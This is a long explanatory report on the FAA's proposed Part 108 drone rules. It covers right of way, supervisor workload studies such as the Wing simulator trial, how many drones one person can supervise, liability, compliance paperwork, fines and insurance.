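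Drone companies also have a reasonable case. A receiver that picks up a transmitter miles away gives software a minute to respond, which no small camera is likely to match. A transmitter also makes the aircraft visible to other crewed aircraft with receivers. The United States has just over 200,000 registered private aircraft, and the FAA expected more than a million commercial drones by the end of 2025, so it may be cheaper to equip the aircraft than the drones. Both totals overstate how many would need new equipment, because many of the aircraft already carry ADS-B transmitters and most of the drones will never fly out of their operators' sight.

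The two sides also disagree about who should pay. Pilots say drone operators should. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B on every crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided it would cost too much. Some pilots also dislike being easy to track and told GAO they worried about noise enforcement.

The compromise depends on a cheap transmitter that is still mostly a plan. The FAA already has a standard for a simpler beacon, but it told GAO that no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of development costs. In 2024 the FAA tested portable ADS-B devices. The signal weakened depending on where the pilot put the device in the cockpit, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built, and these losses could multiply. A pilot could therefore switch on the device and expect a drone to give way when the drone could not detect the aircraft.

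The FAA reopened the comment period on these subjects for 14 days from 28 January 2026. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments it had counted discussed right of way. The FAA's seven questions were all about making crewed aircraft detectable, not about sensors on drones. They covered which transmitters exist, how soon others could reach the market, whether pilots could stay anonymous and whether a device should warn the pilot when it fails. The questions suggest that the agency was still leaning towards transmitters, although it could also adopt a wider sensor requirement.

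GAO published its findings a week later. It interviewed about two dozen companies, associations and public bodies, a sample too small to represent the industry. It mainly criticized the FAA's planning. The FAA wants every aircraft, including drones, to share its position electronically by about 2035, but it had not worked out who would do what or by when. Its timetable for detect and avoid ran to 2030 but listed no milestones after 2026. FAA officials said their limited resources had gone to the new rule and to waivers. GAO recommended that the FAA set out roles, costs and milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

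GAO also recorded statements that are hard to reconcile with the FAA's proposal. In December 2025, Department of Transportation officials said that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft. In August 2025, the FAA, part of the same department, had proposed letting drones rely on ADS-B and similar broadcasts across most of the country. The FAA also criticised the 2022 committee for recommending that crewed aircraft without transmitters give way to drones, because some of those aircraft may be unable to. Under the FAA's own proposal, they would have to give way in most rural airspace.

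Two other ideas might narrow the gap. ASSURE's *A54 Final Report* (2021) proposed reserving blocks of airspace to separate drones from aircraft that do not broadcast. That would suit a spraying pilot who knows the night before which fields to treat, but not a medical helicopter. The Department of Transportation is also testing whether mobile networks could make aircraft visible to each other, using an app for up to 2,000 private pilots and a module for up to 200 drones. The temporary radio waiver for those tests runs until October 2029, according to Mondaq's *From Bars To Blue Sky*, so the tests may not help the first companies to fly under Part 108.

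### Dividing the work by time

The time available is the best guide to whether a person or the software should act.

| Situation | Time to act | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Camera finds an aircraft at close range | Seconds | Software on the drone |
| Motor or sensor fails | Seconds | Software on the drone |
| Broadcasting aircraft approaches from miles away | About a minute | Software, unless a person acts sooner |
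| Drone disappears on a shared route | Minutes | Software holds launches; a person investigates |
| Emergency crew needs the airspace | Minutes | A person |
| Storm is on its way | Tens of minutes | A person, with automatic wind limits |
| Link to the drone is lost | None | Software on the drone |

A person could still influence urgent cases by setting limits beforehand, such as a height below which a drone must never descend to avoid traffic. During the manoeuvre itself, the supervisor should probably not intervene. Langelier told the National Academies workshop that a collision-avoidance system might need to take some control away from the operator during the event, and even grey out information on the screen. The operator should then learn at once what the aircraft had done. She also saw a need for some way to override the software, but it is difficult to decide when the override should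 work. If it were always available, a startled supervisor could cancel a correct descent. It would be safer to unlock it once the other aircraft has passed.

If the link to a drone is lost, a supervisor cannot intervene, whatever licence they hold or controls they have. The Part 108 proposal would require companies to have a procedure for this and to show that they have adequate radio or mobile coverage. The drone usually flies home or lands, which can take several minutes, and it may encounter a helicopter on the way.

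Some companies keep their ADS-B receiver or radar on the ground. If its warnings reach the drone only over the link that has failed, the drone flies home without them. Drones that travel out of sight should therefore carry their own receiver and avoidance software, or have a second, independent link. The supervisor can still warn others, because a drone on a preset route home is predictable. They can tell air traffic control where it is going and call the pilot spraying a field under the route.

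## How many drones one person can supervise

A supervisor usually needs no more than a minute to keep one drone away from a helicopter. If a second drone needs help during that minute, it has to wait, and in a large enough fleet some drone is always waiting. The number of drones one person can supervise depends on how often each drone needs attention and how long the supervisor spends on it each time.

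### Fan-out

In the early 2000s robotics researchers put this into a formula. They gave the name fan-out to the largest number of robots one person can handle, and estimated it like this:

fan-out = (time a robot runs unattended ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose a drone flies for 600 seconds between problems, and each problem takes 20 seconds of the supervisor's time. In that time the supervisor can deal with 30 other drones, so the fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, is 31.

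One person could supervise 31 drones only by working without a break, and only if the drones needed help one at a time. If the 600 and 20 seconds are averages and problems come at random, queueing theory predicts that a drone would wait about 80 seconds on average before the supervisor started helping it. In that time, the helicopter and the delivery drone in the earlier example would close a gap of four miles. The average wait falls to about 16 seconds with 16 drones and about eight seconds with ten.

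Mary Cummings, who ran the experiment on bored supervisors, later helped refine the formula to include the time a drone waits for the supervisor as well as the time each intervention takes. If the supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice and understand a problem and another 20 to deal with it, the fan-out drops from 31 to 16.

The formula does not work in bad weather, because every drone needs attention at once. If a gust front reached all 31 drones together and the supervisor dealt with them in turn, the last one would wait ten minutes.

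For some jobs, the supervisor can solve that problem with a single command to the whole fleet. Wing's pilots can pause all new deliveries with one action, which takes no longer for 100 drones than for ten. Drones already in the air finish their trips and return. The time the supervisor spends acting then matters much less than whether they notice the weather and whether the same response suits every drone.

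Fan-out remains useful for jobs where each drone needs its own help. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional drone pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore headsets showing a three-dimensional model of the site, and could take over one drone by hand while software flew the rest. They kept track of the mission with five to ten drones, but with more, they stopped following it and reacted to alerts.

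Six pilots are a small group, and drones close to walls need more help than drones crossing open sky. Delivery companies expect their pilots to work largely by reacting to alerts, so doing so is not necessarily a failure.

### Six Wing pilots and 76 drones

The simulator study that Oregon State University ran with Wing in 2024 is the most detailed test of that way of working. Adams and colleagues suspected that the ratio of drones to people is a poor guide when the aircraft are as automated as Wing's, and predicted that pilots would not perform worse with a larger fleet.

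The pilots were all Wing employees with remote pilot certificates. In a Wing training facility, they sat at a close copy of their usual desk and supervised simulated deliveries over an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas and Fort Worth. Each worked two one-hour sessions on the same day. In the first session, three pilots had ten launch sites and an average of 27 drones in the air, and the other three had 24 sites and 31 drones. In the second session, all six had 24 sites and an average of 76 drones. That average was about 90 in the first week of testing and 62 in the second, and the researchers could not find out why. A seventh pilot took part, but a wrong simulator setting made that pilot's results unusable.

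Every session had the same six ten-minute blocks. One crewed aircraft came close in the second block, and two did in the fourth. The researchers planned these encounters so that the pilots had to watch the aircraft but didn't need to stop deliveries. In the last block the weather report changed to strong wind or low cloud, and the pilots were supposed to pause the operation. The other three blocks were uneventful.

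An algorithm estimated each pilot's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using data from a chest strap, eye-tracking glasses, armbands, a microphone and a sound meter. Adams and colleagues treated scores below 20 as underload and scores of 60 or more as overload. In each block, the pilots also rated their own workload twice and answered three questions testing their awareness of the situation. The researchers used a computer model to predict the workload in each condition from the average number of drones that had been in the air.

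| | 10 sites, small fleet | 24 sites, small fleet | 24 sites, large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average drones in the air | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload the model predicted | 78 | 78 | 92 |
| Workload the sensors indicated | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload the pilots reported (as a percentage of the maximum) | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 93% | 93% | 96% |

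The model predicted overload in every condition, but none occurred. The sensor estimates stayed mostly in the normal range and sometimes fell into underload. Adding drones did not significantly change overall workload. It had a reliable effect only in the block with two crewed aircraft, mostly in the later minutes, and the effect was very small. The pilots clicked and scrolled about a fifth less with the large fleet.

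These results show that supervising more drones need not overload a pilot, at least for an hour on a well-automated system. Adams and colleagues went too far in writing that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse.

### The workload formula

The model's failure matters because regulators may one day rely on similar models. The model's central formula came from an earlier ASSURE project for the FAA, and Julie Adams of Oregon State was the first author of that work too.

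ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) began with a review of about 100 earlier papers. The review found no field study in which people supervised real vehicles on missions like those companies plan. Most participants had no remote pilot certificate, the number of vehicles ranged from two to twenty, and very few studies measured safety outcomes such as collisions or lost drones. There was too little data to model workload above 10 to 15 drones.

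The team therefore adapted IMPRINT Pro, a program that the US Army Research Laboratory developed to estimate how many people a system needs. The standard version adds the same workload for every extra drone, so 76 drones would be 76 times as much work to watch as one. That is plainly wrong for someone scanning a map, because people do not study every dot in turn. The team replaced the straight line with a logarithm:

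w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload of watching the fleet, a is the workload of watching one drone, n is the number of drones, ln is the natural logarithm, and r sets how fast workload grows. The researchers chose r = 0.5 for the Wing study, based on ASSURE's modelling and an earlier field study with about 100 robots.

| Drones (n) | Workload if each drone adds the same amount | Workload with the logarithm, r = 0.5 |
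|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1a | 1.00a |
| 10 | 10a | 2.15a |
| 30 | 30a | 2.70a |
| 76 | 76a | 3.17a |
| 100 | 100a | 3.30a |

Going from 30 drones to 76 raises the workload of watching them from 2.70a to 3.17a, about 17%. Each doubling of the fleet adds roughly 0.35a, so going from one drone to two adds as much work as going from 50 to 100.

ASSURE used a logarithm of this kind to simulate delivery supervisors with up to 100 drones. Across 8,875 runs, the length and pattern of shifts made no significant difference. Fleet size and the number of drones launched at once often had the largest effects, although most effects were small. The large number of runs does not make this strong evidence, because the formula already assumes that extra drones add little work. ASSURE had also planned to test some of the results on people. Its *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components* mentions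 a small experiment with drone deliveries on a campus, but in 2021 the team dropped that part of the project and expanded the modelling.

The Wing study then tested the formula with real pilots. The formula predicted about three times as much workload as the sensors indicated. It also predicted that the large fleet would raise workload by 18%, but the sensors showed almost no change. Its largest error was for two crewed aircraft approaching while a pilot was supervising the large fleet. The formula counted the two encounters as separate tasks and added their workloads, which gave 119, while the sensors indicated 27.

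Adams and colleagues blamed the limits of the software and the lack of good workload models for this kind of job. Their eye-tracking data point to a simpler reason. The pilots spent most of their time looking at the display of crewed aircraft. In the sessions with small fleets, each pilot looked at Wing's display for about eleven minutes on average, or roughly 24 seconds per drone in the air. With the large fleet, the average was under ten minutes, or less than eight seconds per drone.

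So the pilots were watching an area of sky and deciding whether the fleet should keep flying in it, not really watching drones one by one. A formula for the effort of watching each drone would not describe their work. The number of crewed aircraft in that area does not depend on how many drones Wing has there.

### What the Wing pilots did not have to do

The low workload may partly reflect the experiment's design. No drone failed during the sessions. The pilots could not order a drone to land immediately, because Adams and colleagues left out that command, saying pilots very rarely use it. The pilots also didn't have to talk to staff at the launch sites, although they normally do, or reply to messages on their screen.

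The Wing study's most important omission may be conversation. A working group sponsored by NASA began by looking for the best ratio of operators to aircraft. According to Commercial UAV News, research presented at the group's 2025 meeting identified communication as the main cause of changes in workload and performance, ahead of the number of drones. The group now also considers how busy the airspace is, how large an area the operator covers and what the operator's role is. This supports the Wing study's conclusion that numbers alone are a poor guide, but it also suggests that the pilots in that study had a light workload during their hour because nobody called them.

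The order of the sessions is another problem, because all six pilots had the small fleet first. Many told the researchers that they had felt busier at the start because they didn't know what to expect. If familiarity made the second session easier while the extra drones made it harder, the two effects could have cancelled out. Giving half the pilots the large fleet first would have helped separate the effects.

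Six people are also too few to show that no difference exists. Adams and colleagues calculated that their design had an 89% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but that calculation rests on assumptions about how consistent each pilot would be, and the study could easily miss a small effect. The pilots were all men aged 28 to 45 who worked for Wing and had supervised drones for more than three years on average. A newly hired flight coordinator with five hours of experience might do worse.

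Wing supplied the pilots, the simulator and some of the staff who ran the sessions, and it benefits if regulators stop caring about how many drones each pilot supervises. A research award connected with NASA funded the work. To their credit, Adams and colleagues published enough detail for readers to find the study's weak points themselves.

The awareness scores are inflated because the questions were easy. Two of the three questions in each block asked whether the pilot expected the system's state to change in the next few minutes, and the right answer was nearly always no. The other asked which crewed aircraft was behaving most erratically, and in the quiet blocks any aircraft on the screen counted as correct.

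The pilots did much worse in the weather block, which was a harder test. In the first session, four of the six still gave a wrong answer more than two minutes after the weather report changed, in most cases because they had not noticed the change or had not paused deliveries. Three were still wrong nearly six minutes after the change. In the second session, with the large fleet, one of those three was wrong again at the same point.

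The display made the change in wind from 12 to 22 knots easy to miss. It showed the wind as coded text, which changed from "16012KT" to "17022KT" without any flash or sound. Wing's real weather tools are different, so the delay is weak evidence of how its pilots respond to weather at work. An automatic alarm for high wind would probably have removed most of the delay.

These lapses happened with the small fleets, so the number of drones probably did not cause them. But a lapse can do more harm with a larger fleet. Suppose each delivery flight lasts 15 minutes. Keeping 30 drones in the air means launching two a minute, and keeping 76 up means launching about five. A pilot who took six minutes to notice the wind would launch 12 more drones into it with the smaller fleet and about 30 with the larger one. The pilot might feel no busier with the larger fleet, and no workload sensor would detect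 the difference.

*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) summarises research that links very low workload, as well as very high workload, to poorer performance. The Wing pilots' ratings of their own workload with the large fleet were, on average, just inside the underload range. An hour is too short to show what happens to attention over a whole shift.

Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to look for what does make the job harder, such as the size of the area, how densely drones fill it and how varied it is. No results from that phase seem to be public yet.

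### A hundred robots in the field

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of a commander in charge of 100 real robots, including rotor drones and ground vehicles, at a US Army site for urban training. The exercise was part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

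The commander did not steer the robots. Adams compared the job to a quarterback choosing a play and adjusting it slightly. According to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, each period of overload lasted only a few minutes, and the commanders often worked in difficult temperatures and wind. Adams told The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* that the work was a first step and not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

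Completing the mission is a low standard for civil flying. An exercise on a closed military site can succeed even if some robots crash. When drones fly over a suburb, a supervisor who is overloaded for a few minutes could miss a helicopter they needed to see.

The commander was responsible for about as many machines as the busiest Wing pilots, but only the commander became overloaded. This was probably because the commander had to keep choosing tasks for different kinds of robots among buildings, while Wing's software assigned and flew every delivery. ASSURE's researchers found a similar contrast on paper when they compared parcel delivery with a team of up to 11 drones setting controlled fires along a ridge. The fire supervisor had nearly twice as many different tasks, even though the delivery supervisor might have 100 drones.

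Errors in the machines' reports add work too. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that entered robots in a DARPA competition to explore tunnels and caves. The team designed the robots to work almost entirely alone, with one human supervisor. In the first field event, the robots sometimes misidentified objects or reported them in the wrong place. The team then gave the supervisor ways to step in, including a joystick. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew larger and more complex.

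That is closer to the older theory than to the Wing results. A supervisor has to check each robot that might be wrong, so the work grows with the number of robots. Delivery drones avoid this only while their supervisors can trust what the drones report. If a software update made 76 drones report doubtful altitudes, as happened to two of Amazon's drones in Oregon, the pilot's job would become much more like the tunnel supervisor's.

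### When the fleet changes size

A supervisor's fleet can also grow within seconds. A colleague may hand over drones before a break, or one control centre may fail and another take over its flights.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how jumps in the number of drones affect the people watching them. Thirty-four volunteers watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished during each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour and rate their workload. The number of drones changed from clip to clip, ranging from four to 24.

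When the number of drones changed by two or four, accuracy showed no clear pattern. Small increases tended to feel easier than no change, and small decreases tended to feel harder, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. When the number changed by eight or more, accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Volunteers said sudden increases left them stressed or panicky.

The researchers recruited volunteers from the public online, and a real control centre would raise an alarm if a drone vanished. Hunt and colleagues say that software can do most of this kind of monitoring. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how many drones a professional can supervise. But it gives a reason to test handovers, because a pilot who can supervise 20 drones after a gradual increase may not cope with a jump from eight to 20.

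Companies can control how quickly a fleet grows. In one of ASSURE's examples, launching ten drones every 30 seconds puts 100 in the air in five minutes, while launching one every 30 seconds takes 50 minutes. A backup control centre could pause new launches everywhere before it accepts another centre's drones, so its pilots' workload rises more gradually.

### Whether the law should set a number

An inspector can check a fixed limit on drones per person by counting, and a company under pressure to deliver more parcels cannot argue its way round it. The limit also restricts how many drones one person's mistake can affect.

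It is hard to set one limit for all drone work because the number a person can supervise depends on the job. Five to ten drones stretched professionals who were inspecting simulated buildings. Wing's pilots had about 76 in the air in a simulator without becoming overloaded, and a military commander with 100 robots repeatedly became overloaded but finished the missions. A limit of 10 would be sensible for building inspections but needlessly strict for Wing, and a limit of 76, which would suit Wing on a quiet day, would be unsafe for inspections.

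Even the meaning of N is unclear. In the Wing study, researchers varied a simulator setting called the pilot ratio. Setting it to 45 produced an average of 27 drones in the air, and setting it to 200 produced an average of 76. A company could truthfully describe the second arrangement as 1:200 or 1:76. A rule would have to specify whether N counts drones in flight or all the drones assigned to one person, and whether it is an average or a maximum.

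A regulator could instead limit the work that reaches the supervisor. Suppose alerts, calls and nearby aircraft could fill no more than a fifth of a supervisor's time, or 12 minutes an hour. If nearby aircraft and phone calls take six of those minutes, six remain for problems with the drones. If each drone causes one problem in every ten hours of flight, and each problem takes a minute, the supervisor could have 60 drones. If the company then doubled the area it covers and met twice as much air traffic, aircraft and calls would take all 12 minutes, leaving no time for problems with the drones.

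These figures are invented, but the calculation shows why the rule should include the area. The rule also gives companies a reason to make their drones more reliable, since fewer problems per flight hour would allow them a larger fleet.

A limit on alerts alone would be easy to abuse, because a company could meet it by raising the thresholds so that fewer alerts sound, and the supervisor would then miss more real problems. Making the remaining alerts more insistent can also backfire. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) warns that strong alerts can improve performance in the short term but narrow the operator's attention, so that the operator loses track of the overall situation.

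Testing the supervisor's responses would guard against this. The company would insert false events into a normal shift, such as a wind change, an emergency helicopter, a failed drone or a sudden handover from a colleague, and record how long the supervisor took to act. The events would have to come without warning. In the Wing study, the researchers told most of the pilots roughly when to expect a new weather report, because these reports normally come at set times, and several still missed the change.

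This would not take many tests. If supervisors missed one event in 20, they would have just under a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row. At one test per shift, a single desk would complete 59 tests in about two months. The results would depend on the quality of the test events, but most of the failures in the accident records, such as the crane in Arizona, are easy to rehearse now.

The regulator could then set the time limit according to the harm a delay would cause. If a company launches five drones a minute and its supervisors take two minutes to stop launches, ten more drones will take off after a problem starts. The regulator could cap that number at five, for example. The company could comply by training supervisors to respond within a minute, launching more slowly or having the software stop launches automatically.

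Simulations could help a company prepare for these tests. Part of the NASA-sponsored group is building modelling tools to check the safety of flights with several drones per person before the FAA certifies them, according to DRONELIFE. But the only workload model that researchers have compared with delivery pilots at work was wrong by a factor of about three. That error was on the cautious side, but the next model's may not be. Companies should therefore use simulations to choose which tests to run, and human pilots should still have to pass those tests.

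Small companies may not have the staff or data for any of this, so a fixed number still makes sense for them. The 2022 committee's figure of five drones per pilot would be a reasonable default. It is at the bottom of the range the building-inspection pilots managed, and the FAA has approved fleets of that size. Any company that wanted more would have to show that its supervisors could handle them, much as Manna does in Ireland.

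If Part 108 takes effect as proposed, the FAA could ask for response tests when it reviews how many drones a manufacturer says one coordinator can supervise, but results from the manufacturer's own staff would not be enough. Wing's pilots, for example, have years of practice on Wing's system, so a company that buys the same drones and hires new coordinators should have to repeat the tests with them.

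## Who is responsible when there is no pilot

Under Part 107, the FAA first holds one identifiable person responsible, the remote pilot. The agency can test that person before they fly, and can fine them or suspend their certificate after a violation. In serious cases prosecutors can bring charges. If companies had to prove that their supervisors respond in time, they would share the blame when a supervisor did not.

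Fines and prosecution don't depend on a pilot certificate. The FAA fines hobbyists, who don't need one, and the hobbyist whose drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles in 2025 was sentenced to 14 days in prison. If the FAA stopped requiring the certificate, it would therefore lose the test and the power to suspend pilots. A suspension applies wherever the pilot works. Without that power, a delivery company could dismiss a reckless flight coordinator and a competitor could hire the same person a week later. The proposed security vetting would not prevent this, because it covers terrorism links, immigration status and criminal records.

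The Part 108 proposal would still make a named person, the operations supervisor, "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the company's drones, as quoted in a guide by the Pilot Institute. Part 107 uses almost the same words for the remote pilot, but the supervisor would be responsible for a whole fleet rather than one flight. The company would carry the main responsibility under what DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) calls a "corporate responsibility model". The manufacturer would declare that its design meets standards the FAA has accepted.

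### One bad update

Suppose a contractor inspects power lines with ten drones, and the manufacturer updates their software overnight. The next morning one drone misreads its height, wrongly detects a landing and stops its motors 200 feet above a road, much as two Amazon drones did in Oregon. It falls for less than four seconds and injures a cyclist.

| Who | Part 107 with a waiver | Part 108 proposal |
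|---|---|---|
| Person watching the flight | FAA can fine them or suspend their certificate | FAA has no certificate to suspend |
| Operations supervisor | Role does not exist | Answers for the safety of the fleet |
| Company | Can lose its waiver | Can lose its permit |
| Manufacturer | Has usually declared nothing to the FAA about safety | Has declared that the design meets the standards |

Under Part 107, FAA investigators would ask whether the pilot had checked that the drone was safe to fly. If the pilot had, the FAA would have little to punish, since nobody could have stopped the drone from falling. But the FAA has much less authority over the manufacturer, which made the error.

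Under Part 108 the FAA could ask the contractor why it installed the update on all ten drones at once. It could also ask the manufacturer for its test results and flight data, which the Pilot Institute says manufacturers would have to keep for at least two years. This is a better way to find out what went wrong and stop it happening to other owners of the same model.

The cyclist could sue the contractor and the manufacturer in either case, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence and manufacturers for defective products. The proposal would affect regulators' powers more than who pays damages. A signed declaration might still help the cyclist's lawyers, who could compare the drone with what the manufacturer had promised.

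The declaration's value depends on who checks it. Ernst, in *The Fine Print of Part 108*, reads the draft as making the manufacturer fully liable for its declaration, but asks who would validate it. He also points out that manufacturers may help write the industry standards they later declare they have met. His concern is reasonable, although the FAA would have to accept each standard first.

Secrecy could also weaken the system. A manufacturer would hold most of the evidence about its own mistakes, and a company like Wing, which both designs and flies its drones, would hold nearly all of it. EPIC, a privacy group, asked the FAA to make information on crashes and losses of control public so that people can hold operators accountable. Public reporting seems a fair condition for dropping the pilot certificate requirement.

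### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a pilot on duty can make it harder to see who caused an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator barely controlled. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them.

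Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The blame was not entirely misplaced, because federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety procedures, and only the driver was convicted.

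A remote pilot with 76 drones on the screen is in a worse position than that driver, who could at least have watched the road. The NTSB assigned a code for pilot control in Amazon's cart accident, although the narrative describes no pilot mistake. This suggests that drone pilots can be blamed in the same way.

Removing the word "pilot" would not settle who is responsible. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service staff, cites research in which people held even the occupants of fully automated cars responsible, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee harm. The public might blame a flight coordinator just as readily, and the FAA could hold an operations supervisor legally responsible for a hundred drones that the supervisor did not design, test or buy.

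Each party should be responsible for what it can control. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on drone swarms in emergencies, recommends that humans control a mission's purpose and limits rather than its every movement. On that principle, the supervisor would be responsible for launching into a forecast storm, and the manufacturer for a faulty altitude reading.

### Grounds to refuse

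Defenders of the certificate can reply that personal liability makes people careful. It also helps them refuse unsafe flights. Under Part 107, the pilot must make sure the drone will not pose an undue hazard if control is lost. A pilot whose manager wants to launch in high wind can answer that their own certificate is at stake. A coordinator can only warn that the company might get into trouble, and the manager may be willing to take that risk.

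*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) gives the argument some support. In its experiment, 274 people recruited online oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible actions, and a simulated AI greyed out unsafe ones, leaving each participant six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

People with one permitted action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Accuracy improved only in the group with one action, where the software left people no choice.

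This suggests that a coordinator who doesn't steer the drone by hand could still feel responsible, as long as they can choose between, say, holding position, landing and changing course. But the participants were not professionals, and nothing real was at stake. People can also feel responsible without being careful.

Fear of punishment can also make people hide mistakes. NASA's reporting system works partly because the FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. Certified pilots also don't always refuse when they should, since the one in Orlando let the show continue. The FAA could protect refusals directly by forbidding companies to punish a coordinator who declines to launch.

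### Twenty-six filings

Holding a company responsible takes paperwork, because the FAA can only judge a company by its records. Under the proposal, a farmer would apply for a permit at least 120 days ahead, according to the Pilot Institute, then report flight totals every month and list the drones in use every year. Those reports would add up to 26 over a two-year permit if nothing goes wrong. A farmer who keeps the drone within sight under Part 107 takes a free online refresher every two years and reports only serious accidents.

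The experience requirement could disqualify occasional users. A farmer who flew a ten-minute fence check every fortnight would log about 4.3 hours a year, short of the five hours a coordinator needs on that model of drone every 12 months.

Larger operators would gain more. The Pilot Institute describes a pipeline company that manages 20 waivers and could replace them with one certificate. But a small firm could need a certificate too. Survey permits only go up to Category 3, and Category 4 begins where a group of 100 or more people is within half a mile. A two-person firm flying a single drone out of sight to inspect a city-centre bridge would therefore need a certificate, and with it a full safety management system. Ernst supports the requirement but wants a version scaled to small contractors, which would be sensible.

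The Commercial Drone Alliance, an industry group, told the government that security vetting could extend to anyone with "unescorted access" to drones or their cargo. According to Commercial UAV News, the alliance fears this would include restaurant staff and package handlers. If so, a burger restaurant with 20 employees might need 20 background checks before a drone could collect an order. Amazon also objected to the security rules, while the airlines' lobby group supported them.

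Some complaints are exaggerated. According to DroneXL, the Pilot Institute warned that ending Part 107 waivers would "ground thousands of businesses" that fly beyond visual line of sight or plan to. The FAA had approved just over 1,000 waivers for these flights by December 2025, so many of those businesses must still have been at the planning stage.

Police and fire services have a more specific problem. DRONERESPONDERS (2025), which represents public safety drone teams, called the requirements "onerous, overburdensome and cost prohibitive" and said the draft assumes automated flights along planned routes, whereas a police drone may have to follow a suspect. Police in Irving, Texas, warned that the rule could ground a programme that had helped officers tell an airsoft gun from a real firearm. The airsoft example is Irving's own, but much of the department's wording matches a template that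 DRONERESPONDERS gave its members, so the two complaints are not independent.

DRONELIFE expects government agencies to keep flying under a separate set of waivers for public aircraft. Volunteer fire companies and charities that search for missing people may not qualify for those waivers, and they are among the groups least able to handle the paperwork.

If a dealer held the permit and ran drones for 20 farms, the filings would be spread across all of them, and farmers with one drone each might avoid much of the paperwork. Small users may not get a much lighter final rule. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation's chief of staff said that what was already public was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. He also said the department did not want to protect established companies, which is hard to reconcile with fixed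 costs that burden newcomers most.

### Fines and insurance

The FAA has fined both individuals and companies, and has often settled for much less than it first demanded. It sought $10,000 from Raphael Pirker for a 2011 flight over the University of Virginia and accepted $1,100. It proposed $1.9 million against SkyPan, an aerial photography company, for 65 unauthorised flights over New York and Chicago, and settled in 2017 for $200,000. In 2024 the agency announced proposed fines totalling $341,413 against 27 drone operators, an average of about $12,600.

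These cases are too few and too different to show whether the FAA treats companies more gently than individuals, but the same fine clearly hurts an individual more. Since 2024, the maximum fine for unsafe or unauthorised drone flights has been $75,000 per violation. That is nearly eleven months' pay for a pilot earning $40 an hour. For Amazon, at 6,000 flights a day, it equals $12.50 for each flight in a single day.

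Suspending a company's permission to fly would hurt far more, and the FAA would keep that power under Part 108. But the FAA might hesitate to suspend a company that delivers a city's prescriptions, whereas suspending one pilot disrupts almost nobody. Smaller sanctions, such as capping daily flights until the company fixes a fault, would be easier to impose.

Insurers could also add pressure. Britain requires liability insurance for commercial drone flights, while the United States does not generally require it for Part 107 operators. Aviation policies have traditionally limited cover to named pilots or to pilots with certain licences and flying hours. An insurer would need another way to judge the risk of flights without a pilot.

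The aviation insurer Global Aerospace (2026) advised drone operators that they will have to prove that whole systems work reliably, rather than justify each mission separately. It expects programmes that depend heavily on human intervention to struggle. This is safety advice, not a condition of cover, but it suggests what underwriters may ask about. An insurer could also require a small company's coordinators to pass the existing Part 107 test, which would probably cost less than auditing the company's own training.
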